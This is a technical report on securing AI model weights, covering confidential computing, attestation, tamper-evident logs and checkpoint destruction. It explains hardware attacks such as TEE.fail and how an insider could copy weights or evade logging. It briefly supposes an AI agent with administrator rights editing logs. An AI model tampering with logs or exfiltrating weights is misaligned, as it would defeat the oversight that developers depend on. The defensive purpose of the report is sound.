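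Outside evaluators also need access to dangerous checkpoints. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. RAND's rules bar third parties from the weights. A developer can meet both demands by having evaluators work on its own machines, where they run their tests through a narrow interface and take away only the results. However, the developer could watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret until the day of the test, or by agreeing in advance which logs the developer may read.

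### The cost to researchers

Much existing research software is written for users who can read the weights. RAND says that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) fit none of its three kinds of interface. Interpretability may help developers detect dangerous behaviour, so security rules that slow it down could make that behaviour harder to detect.

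An output cap hits this work especially hard. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes for every token. A full record of its internal activity then takes

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 MB per token.

A researcher capped at 1 GB a month could take out the records for 500 tokens, or about a page of text. The experts who advised RAND argued heatedly about such caps, which some called incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

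Other burdens affect the whole company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements, which cover much more than access to weights, slow its releases.

RAND replies that better interfaces can remove much of the conflict. An interpretability researcher can analyse terabytes of internal activity on the protected server and export only a chart of a few kilobytes. Someone who only wants to try a new method can often use a small or open model, which needs no protection. But somebody has to build these tools, and if they are slow or unreliable, researchers under pressure will look for ways around them, perhaps by asking for a "temporary" copy on a less protected machine.

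The strictest limits would probably affect most employees very little, because they never need to open a checkpoint. The few dozen people who train and study the strongest models bear most of the burden, so a developer should build the interfaces they need before it removes their access.

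## Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

Access rules control who may request use of a checkpoint, but they do less to protect the machine that runs it. Someone who controls that machine's operating system or can open its case may be able to read the weights from memory without requesting access.

### Stored, moving and in use

Weights on a disk are stored, weights crossing a network are moving, and weights in memory during a calculation are in use. Ordinary encryption works well for stored and moving weights because nobody needs to read them at that point. AES-256, a common cipher, scrambles a file with a key of 256 random bits, and a thief who copies the encrypted weights without the key cannot use them. In 2024 the NSA advised companies to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that releases the keys on demand, according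 to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024).

Weights in use are harder to protect because the processor has to multiply the unencrypted values. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the answer is 2. Ordinary encryption turns the 0.5 into what looks like a random number, and multiplying by that gives a meaningless result. Cryptographers have invented ciphers that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for large models. A server therefore normally decrypts the weights and keeps them readable in memory while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones, can then read them.

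### How a server gets the key

Confidential computing keeps the unencrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers a confidential mode on its AI chips.

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server with Intel and Nvidia chips. The Intel processor starts a virtual machine in memory that it encrypts with a key the hypervisor never receives. It also computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement, and signs it with a secret key that Intel has certified. The signed measurement is called an attestation, and the Nvidia chip produces its own.

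The server sends both attestations to a key service, which the developer runs elsewhere. The key service checks that the signatures come from genuine, up-to-date hardware and that the hash is on a list of approved programs. It also checks that the attestation includes a random number it sent moments earlier, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If every check passes, the service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

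The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted link. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this link carried about 10 GB a second to each chip. At that rate, eight chips could load a model compressed to 1 TB in about 13 seconds, if the disks could supply the data fast enough. The chips compute with the decrypted weights, but the host's operating system can't read them. If an intruder replaces the approved program with one that copies the weights to a disk, the new program's hash won't match the approved list, and the key service will refuse the request for the decryption key.

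### Who still has to be trusted

The cloud company's administrators can still switch the server off, but they can no longer read its memory through the hypervisor. The same protection applies against other customers on the machine, a hacker who takes over the host's operating system, and the developer's own administrators if they don't control the key service.

The developer still has to trust the chip maker. If the maker certified a false signing key, by mistake or under government pressure, the key service could release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

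The developer also has to trust the people who wrote the approved program. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program would still pass attestation if it contained a forgotten debugging function that prints the weights, or a software package that an attacker altered before the developer approved the program. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the program while it is running may also be able to read the weights from inside.

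Whoever controls the approved list has the most direct route to the weights, because they could add the hash of a copying program and the key service would then release the key to it. Changes to the list therefore need the same protection as a request to copy the whole checkpoint, with a second approver and a waiting period. The key service's master key needs similar protection. For instance, it could be split among several people.

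### Confidential inference

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a joint design for confidential inference, which means running a finished model in a way that protects both the weights and the customers' text. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out what a production system of this kind has to cover. The customer's question stays encrypted until it reaches a protected environment, where the model runs isolated from the host. The answer leaves encrypted, and the customer decrypts it. The customer can check the attestation before sending anything, so they don't have to trust the operator's claim about which program will process the question.

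Such a system would let a developer run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own, including a customer's servers. That appeals to banks or government agencies whose data can't leave the building. Running the model on a customer's servers is also the riskiest arrangement for the weights, because the customer can open the machines.

Confidential inference makes routine work harder too. Every software update changes the hash, so a developer that updates its servers daily has to amend the approved list daily, and its approvers may stop reading the changes. After a suspected break-in, investigators can't simply inspect the protected memory. Nvidia's profiler, a tool for finding slow code, switches off much of its tracing in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

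Gekker and colleagues say Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to models that serve customers. They point out that most such work neglects training, although training systems hold equally sensitive files, including intermediate checkpoints.

### How much it slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of this protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same disks and chips.

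| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering on one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering on four chips, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight chips, same model | About 3% |
| Answering on one chip, unmodified software | 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

The large slowdown for unmodified software comes mainly from the many small commands that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Encryption increases the time each command takes from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, and a model may need well over a hundred commands for every token. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence once and sending it as a single bundle. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, bundling cut the protected running time from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time.

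Encryption slows training because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data and have to encrypt all of it. A 100-day training run would take roughly 11 to 15 days longer. A developer racing a competitor would notice that delay much more than a 3 per cent rise in the cost of answering customers.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low figures, but their method is careful. An early uncontrolled run showed a 16 per cent slowdown on a workload where the true figure was about 2 per cent, because a previous test had left the chip in a bad state. Their results also fit earlier work on Nvidia's older H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study that found that data transfer between the main processor and the AI chip was an important source of delay.

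The measurements don't cover the largest models. The eight B200 chips in a server have about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total, so 2 TB of weights would need at least two servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure encrypted traffic between servers. They also didn't test whether the protection withstands an attack.

### TEE.fail and the other physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on the newest protected processors from Intel and AMD. It came weeks after two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on an older type of memory.

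The attackers place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted data that passes through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They needed control of the host's operating system as well as physical access, because the interposer could record only one of the server's memory channels and they had to direct the data they wanted onto it.

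The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone who learns the encrypted form of a known number can recognise that number when it appears again. When a processor signs a message, it looks up values in a table, and its secret key determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of every table entry, then watched which entries the processor fetched. They recovered Intel's attestation key from the sequence of fetches in a single signature.

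With that key they could sign a false attestation for any program on any machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads unprotected while passing the attestation checks. They didn't steal a developer's weights, but an attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key at home and ask a key service with lax checks to release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted checkpoint and a way to reach the key service.

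A developer can block this by listing the individual processors it uses and refusing attestations from all others. The attacker then has to open one of the listed machines, which probably sit behind locked doors. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checking that a processor is in a known data centre.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop such physical attacks, and according to SC Media neither company plans a fix. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Both companies' documents had already said that these products don't fully protect against someone with physical access. But many buyers choose confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever operates the machine, and that usually includes the technicians.

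Some attacks on protected hardware need no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. It also includes a flaw Google found in 2025 that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the key service should reject any machine without them.

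Confidential computing is therefore still worth using against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, especially with an overhead of 3 per cent. It is much weaker against a state that can put a technician in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

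### A dedicated module for weights

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues proposes a stronger device, the secure weight module. The more than 20 leaders and experts whose views shaped the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities and the module eighth.

A hardware security module can sign messages with a key that never leaves the device. The proposed module would similarly store a model's weights and perform every calculation inside one sealed enclosure. It would have no operating system, no hypervisor and no general-purpose commands. Today's protected servers depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. A simpler device would have fewer components to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it can't output its weights.

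Inside the module, the weights would sit in memory that can be written only once. Questions, intermediate results and answers would use a separate area, and fixed wiring would prevent weights from crossing into it. An independent monitor would watch for any operation that isn't part of running the model. If someone drilled into the enclosure, the module would erase its secrets.

Nobody has built a hardware security module with the processing power of a full AI accelerator; existing modules contain fairly simple chips. Current standards for tamper resistance don't explicitly cover attacks by states, and leading firms estimate that protection against such attacks would take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years away, and suggest that it should slow a model by less than 10 per cent.

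Even a perfectly secure module would have to output the model's answers, so a rival could still use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The agenda treats limiting this leakage as an unsolved research problem. Someone also has to decide who creates, holds and replaces the module's keys, and how to update its software without invalidating its attestations. The design suits a finished model much better than one in training, because training changes the weights constantly.

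Irregular, which co-wrote the confidential inference design, employs three of the agenda's twelve authors and sells security assessments to AI companies. The paper discloses this and says that RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The proposal is reasonable as a research project, but it can't protect a checkpoint that exists now.

### The cryptographic warnings of December 2026

Attestation and key delivery depend on the mathematics behind signatures and encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Their joint statement didn't name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

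The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that one of its models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the joint warning referred to this work. The NSA had mentioned several companies, and its guidance still recommends both standards.

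Outside cryptographers consider Anthropic's attack far from practical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said it would need unrealistic computing resources, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

Encryption of stored weights is probably the least exposed part. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* reports that the NSA's list of approved algorithms still includes AES-256. If a developer had to change ciphers, one processor core could encrypt 2 TB in about two and a half minutes at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. The new cipher wouldn't protect a copy a thief had already taken.

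Key delivery is more exposed. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. An attacker who has recorded both an encrypted checkpoint and the message that delivered its key could decrypt the checkpoint once the key exchange can be broken. This matters less for most checkpoints than for medical records or state secrets, because a ten-year-old model will probably be far less capable than the free models available by then.

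Attestation signatures raise a different problem, because forging one in ten years won't help anyone who wants a key today. But if the signature method became breakable while the chips were still in use, an attacker could forge attestations for every chip that relies on it, without tampering with the hardware. The attacker might also be able to sign malicious firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The signatures on a developer's logs would face the same risk. Intel's current attestations use a type of signature that a large enough quantum computer could forge.

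Developers may be unable to replace the signature method in a chip, although they can replace a cipher in software. The NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys that attestation starts from) "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

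The rule doesn't apply to ordinary commercial data centres, but an AI developer that buys thousands of chips could set the same condition. It could also ask for chips that combine two unrelated signature methods, since a forger would then have to break both. For chips already in use, the key service can accept requests only from known machines on a private network, so a forged signature alone isn't enough to get the key.

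## Recording every copy in a log that shows tampering

Access rules and encryption protect only the copies of a checkpoint that the developer knows about. The developer needs a register of every copy of every model artefact to find forgotten backups and old test copies before a thief does. It also needs a log of who copied or changed each one, which even an administrator can't alter without detection.

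### The register of checkpoints

The register has one entry for each copy. Four entries for an invented helpful-only model might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Artefact | Hash | Parent | Place | Custodian | Permitted use | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful-only checkpoint, 2 TB | 7c1e | b40a | Weight store | Head of biology testing | Answering test questions | 30 June |
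| 2 | Backup of entry 1, 2 TB | 7c1e | b40a | Backup store | Head of storage | Restoring entry 1 | 30 June |
| 3 | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB | e952 | 7c1e | Test cluster | Head of cyber testing | Simulated attacks | 15 April |
| 4 | LoRA adapter, 6 GB | 03bd | 7c1e | Weight store | A research lead | Study of refusals | 31 May |

Entries 1 and 2 share a hash because the backup is identical to the original. The compressed copy has a different hash, as a fine-tuned version would. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that two different files are related. Without the parent column, entry 3 would look like an unrelated file, and a developer that decided to destroy the helpful-only model could easily leave the compressed copy behind.

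People will forget to fill in such a register, and there are too many files to enter by hand. A training run that saves a checkpoint every half hour produces 4,800 in 100 days. The program that saves, compresses or fine-tunes a model should therefore write the entry itself, including the hash of the file it started from.

The same weights encrypted with two keys give two different files, so each log entry needs two hashes. The hash of the unencrypted weights identifies the model, and the hash of the encrypted file lets staff recognise that file on a disk.

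According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold model parameters, and for measures against copying them to devices the developer doesn't manage. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) generally counts the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. A register of only released versions would leave out these versions, which most need tracking.

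### Signing a model

A large model usually consists of many files, including settings as well as weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing them together. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for the security of open-source software. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. If 2 TB of weights fill 400 files and someone changes one number, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. Google (2025) argues that models need such checks because nobody can tell by inspecting weights whether an attacker has altered them.

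The signer can use a company key or Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the recipient checks a Sigstore signature against the identity of the person or organisation that claims to have made it. Sigstore's public service records signatures in a public log, so a developer with a secret checkpoint would want a private installation, which the signing format allows.

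Model signing is fairly new. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. The open-source signing tool was still labelled "alpha" (early and unfinished) in its October 2025 release, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). When Maruseac and colleagues published the format, it did not yet have fields for the model's version and training data, so the developer's own register has to record each file's parent.

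A signature protects whoever loads the model against a swapped or altered file. It does nothing to prevent theft, because a stolen copy still matches its signature. A thief could use the signature to convince a buyer that the weights are genuine. The format keeps the signature in its own file, so a developer can store it separately from a dangerous checkpoint.

### Why an ordinary log fails against an administrator

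Most servers keep a log by adding lines to a file or database. An administrator who copies a checkpoint at 02:14 can delete the 02:14 line, and the rest will look complete. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed to reveal tampering by an insider with enough access to subvert the logging system. The insider could also be an AI model, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes in its definition of insider threats. An AI agent with an administrator's permissions could edit an ordinary log in seconds.

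The simplest remedy is to send each entry immediately to a machine the administrator doesn't control. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey saw no need for anything more elaborate where a fast, reliable connection to such a machine exists. They mention the investigator Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record. But whoever administers the second machine could alter the log there.

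### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3),

where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Changing entry 2 changes hash 2, which changes hash 3 and every later hash. This alone doesn't stop an administrator, because computing a hash requires no secret. The administrator can change entry 2 and recalculate the rest of the chain in moments. The chain is useful only if someone else has kept a later hash to compare, or if the entries also depend on a secret the administrator no longer has.

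Schneier and Kelsey took the second approach. The logging machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted machine. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute a short code that authenticates the entry and the chain so far, then replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. A hacker who takes over the machine after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501, but can't work backwards to the earlier keys and so can't forge the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the original key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check the whole log.

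The hacker can still write whatever they like from entry 501 onwards. They can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will detect the gap only when it next receives the log. An administrator who controlled the server from the first day could have saved every key before the server erased it. The method therefore works much better against an intruder who arrives later than against the person who set up the server.

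Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with its own key, which depends on the type of entry. For example, a reviewer can receive the keys to log entries about file copies but not to those recording researchers' commands. The encryption also makes a central log less useful to a thief.

The chain is slow to check. According to Crosby and Wallach, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million entries might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Their tree-based method needed 3 KB.

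### A Merkle tree for eight entries

A Merkle tree hashes a log's entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

Suppose each entry's hash is a two-digit number, and the combined hash of two entries is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. If the first two entries have hashes 12 and 45, then 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so their combined hash is 51.

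| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 31, 89, 17, 64, 50, 23 |
| Groups of two | 51, 16, 99, 11 |
| Groups of four | 65, 74 |
| Root | 13 |

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary commits the operator to all eight entries.

An auditor who wants to check that the log includes entry 3 doesn't need the other seven entries. She hashes entry 3 herself, gets 31, and asks the operator for three more hashes: 89, 51 and 74. She then works up the tree:

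3 × 31 + 7 × 89 = 716, which gives 16;

3 × 51 + 7 × 16 = 265, which gives 65;

3 × 65 + 7 × 74 = 713, which gives 13.

The result matches the signed root. If the administrator had altered the entry so that its hash was 32, the same steps would end at 76, and the auditor would know something was wrong.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because many different entries share each two-digit number. Certificate Transparency requires hashes of at least 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash under the hash functions now in use. The specification also adds one byte before hashing an entry and a different byte before hashing a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

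Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three. About a million (2²⁰, or 1,048,576) need 20, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes,

which is less than a short email.

### Proof that today's log extends yesterday's

The auditor also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries and signed a new root. Suppose the log had only six entries yesterday. Its root then combined the first four entries (65) with entries 5 and 6 (99):

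3 × 65 + 7 × 99 = 888, which gives 88.

The auditor kept yesterday's signed root, 88. Today the operator signs a new root, 13, for eight entries and sends her 65, 99 and 11 as proof. She combines 65 with 99 and gets 88, so these two hashes represent yesterday's six entries. She then combines 99 with 11 to get 74, and 65 with 74 to get 13. Today's root therefore contains the same six entries in the same order, followed by two new ones. An operator who had altered entry 3 overnight couldn't supply hashes that give both 88 and the new root.

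For a log of a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The log also takes little computation. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or about 151 million a day. It reached 10,500 a second when other hardware computed the signatures. Such a system could easily record every copy of a checkpoint and every time a server loads one.

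The proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can tamper with it without being caught. The program that requests a copy can ask for proof that its own entry is in the log, while auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, compare each new summary with the last. Their design also lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted, which would help a developer that has to limit how long it keeps records about its staff.

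### Witnesses against a second version of the log

An operator can still keep two logs. Suppose the weight store releases a file only after it receives proof that the request is in the log. The operator gives the store a log that includes the 02:14 request and gives the security team another log without it. Both logs have valid signatures and grow consistently from day to day, so neither the store nor the security team can detect the deception on its own.

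Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Users could discover the second version by comparing the summaries they received, which engineers call gossip, but the specification doesn't define how to do this. Under its rules, users are to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer systems rely on witnesses, which are independent machines that store the last summary they signed. When a witness receives a new summary, it checks the proof that the new log extends the old one and signs the summary only if the proof is correct. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows. Ruling out a second version of the log requires several witnesses and a rule on how many must sign. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users can require enough of these signatures before they trust any proof from the log.

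The number of signatures users require determines how many of the five witnesses the operator must corrupt to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. If users accept two signatures, the operator could show one version to one pair of honest witnesses and the second version to another pair. If users require three, the two versions need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the operator has to corrupt one. If users require four, the two versions need eight signatures and the operator has to corrupt three witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

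A witness sees only the log's name, the number of entries, the time, and some hashes and signatures. An AI developer could therefore use outside witnesses while revealing only roughly how often somebody adds an entry about its checkpoints. It could choose a cloud company, an auditing firm and a rival developer, which are unlikely to conspire with its storage administrator.

Existing witness networks are small. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 of its purpose-built devices. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the devices give less protection than 15 independently operated ones would.

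### An insider who copies a checkpoint

Suppose a storage administrator copies the helpful-only checkpoint to a test server at 02:14, intending to carry it out on a disk later. If he uses the ordinary copying tool, it logs his account, the file's hash and the destination, and the witnesses sign a summary a few minutes later. After that, he can't remove the entry without being detected. The security team can prove that the entry was in the log that night and that nobody has changed it since, but not that he made the copy himself, because someone using his stolen credentials would have left the same entry.

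He might instead read the storage disks directly, without the copying tool, which would leave no log entry to protect. Schneier and Kelsey recognised that an unlogged attack is always possible, and that a careful attacker might add signs of a fake break-in hours after the real one.

A developer can make this harder by tying the log to the decryption key. The key service, which already checks the server's attestation, would release the key only after receiving proof that a witnessed log contained the request. Certificate Transparency has a weaker requirement, because a website can rely on the log's signed promise to add an entry within a fixed time. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, users of newer logs check proofs of inclusion instead. If the key service required such proof, an administrator who copied the disks without making a logged request would get only encrypted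 weights. But someone who controlled a server that had already decrypted the weights wouldn't need a new key, and could still copy them without a log entry.

The administrator could also log a lie, such as calling the copy a routine test of the backups. Crosby and Wallach admit that a dishonest user can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly change or hide an entry afterwards. Witnesses can't catch the lie, because they don't judge what an entry means. The lie may still help investigators, because the administrator can't revise his story when they find the test server.

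Somebody therefore has to read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates three checks on the log's operator from a fourth, which looks for wrongdoing in the entries. It warns that people often forget one or more of the four because the log already seems verified after a few successful checks. A developer that ran only the first three could pass them every hour and still miss a theft recorded in the log.

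A photograph of a screen also leaves no entry. For weights, this hardly matters. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each byte takes two, one photograph captures 2,500 bytes, and photographing 2 TB would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 2,500 = 800 million pictures.

But a 256-bit encryption key takes only 64 characters, so one picture is enough to steal it, or to steal a page of research notes. The developer has to keep keys off screens, for example by storing them in a hardware security module.

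### Comparing independent logs

An insider who avoids one log may still leave traces in others. Suppose the administrator made the 02:14 copy by reading the disks directly and wrote nothing in the register.

| Record | Who runs it | After an approved copy | After the 02:14 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Security team | A request with two names | Nothing |
| Register | Model owners | A new entry | Nothing |
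| Network counters | Network team | 2 TB sent to the approved server | 2 TB sent to the test server |
| Disk inventory | Test server's team | A new file that matches the register | A new file without an entry |

The first two records look normal when read separately, but comparing them with the network counters shows that 2 TB left the store without a request. To hide this, the administrator would also have to falsify the records of two other teams or persuade their staff to help. The comparison also makes a false entry easier to catch, because a "routine backup test" shouldn't send data to a machine outside the backup system.

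This only works if different people control the records. Suppose an insider has a 20 per cent chance of suppressing each of three independent records. The chance of suppressing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If one administrator password opens all three systems, the chance of suppressing all three is 20 per cent.

Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to check separate logs against each other. Two machines regularly exchange the latest hashes of their chains, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. If the weight store and the network monitor do this every ten minutes, an administrator has at most ten minutes to alter a new entry in the store's log before the next exchange. If he alters it later, the store's log will no longer match a hash in the monitor's log. The machines also compare clocks during the exchange and record an error if the times disagree, which helps investigators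 match events across systems.

Comparing the register with what is on the disks can find copies that no log recorded. Staff can search weekly for files whose hashes match a known checkpoint, but compressing or re-encrypting a file changes its hash. To catch those copies, they can look for any file over, say, 100 GB that the register doesn't list. A thief could split the weights into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB each, so staff also have to check for machines whose disks hold 2 TB more than their owners can explain.

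Size is less useful for catching the theft of a small artefact, because a 6 GB adapter could sit on a disk among thousands of similar files. For adapters and keys, the developer depends much more on logging each request before granting access.

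## Destroying checkpoints and recording their destruction

Once a register shows which copies of a checkpoint exist, the developer can destroy the ones it no longer needs. A destroyed copy can no longer be stolen, but deleting a file rarely destroys the data.

### Why a deleted checkpoint often survives

On most computers, deleting a file removes only the entry that records where the file is. The data stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. Large storage systems also keep two or three replicas of each file in case a disk fails, and many keep old versions for weeks so that staff can undo a mistake. Recent backups probably contain the checkpoint too.

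Some copies are easy to overlook. A server that answers users often keeps a copy of the weights on its own disk so that it can restart quickly. If the program running the model crashes, the operating system may write the decrypted weights from memory to a diagnostic file.

A developer can easily delete a 2 TB weights file but forget the 12 TB of training state it saved for resuming training, in which case it still has the model. Staff who search only for the original file's hash will miss compressed copies. Outside evaluators and cloud companies may also hold copies on machines the developer can't search.

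Someone may also be able to rebuild a destroyed checkpoint. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) tests whether replaying a training run's recorded steps can reconstruct the run exactly, including its training state. Where this works, a person with an earlier checkpoint, the training data and the record of the steps needs only computing power to rebuild the deleted checkpoint. A helpful-only version may be even easier to recreate from the ordinary model.

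### Clearing, purging and destroying storage

The usual American reference for making data on disks, tapes and other media unrecoverable is SP 800-88, from the standards institute NIST. The current edition, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. The July draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) described three methods, and the final edition keeps them, according to Blancco, which sells erasure software.

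| Method | What staff do | What it is meant to withstand | The device afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite the data with ordinary commands, or reset the device | Simple attempts to read the data through the normal interface | Usable |
| Purge | Run the device's built-in erase command, destroy the encryption key or demagnetise the disk | The best laboratory techniques | Often usable |
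| Destroy | Burn, melt or dissolve the device | The best laboratory techniques | Unusable |

Clearing a disk is too weak for a dangerous checkpoint because many disks have spare space that ordinary commands can't reach. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a disk has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can access only 900 GB. The other 124 GB may hold scattered fragments of old files, and is nearly enough room for a trillion-parameter model compressed sixteenfold. Overwriting the disk repeatedly doesn't help much, and their draft advises against the old practice of making as many as 39 passes.

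Purging reaches the spare space, but the developer has to trust the manufacturer's erase command. The draft includes a sample statement for an imaginary disk that finds a defect where it stores a key. The disk tries to rewrite the damaged spot, then carries on and reports success if everything else worked, even though a readable key could remain there. Demagnetising doesn't reliably erase flash memory, the kind in most fast disks.

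Even physically destroying a device can leave data recoverable. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on shredding or crushing for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much in a small area. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, twice the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per weight.

A developer that rents cloud storage can't reach the disks, so destroying the encryption key may be its only way to purge them. Standards for this are incomplete. SNIA, a data storage trade association, lists a guide to erasing cloud and virtual storage as still in development.

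### Destroying the key instead of the file

Cryptographic erasure makes an encrypted checkpoint unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Typically, one key encrypts the checkpoint and a second key, called a wrapping key, encrypts the first. A hardware security module stores the wrapping key. Once staff erase the wrapping key from the module, nobody can decrypt the first key, and therefore the checkpoint.

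This usually takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting 2 TB at 200 MB a second would take 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. The encrypted file remains, but a thief would have to guess a 256-bit key. At 10²⁴ guesses a second, trying every key would take

2²⁵⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵³ seconds,

or about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years.

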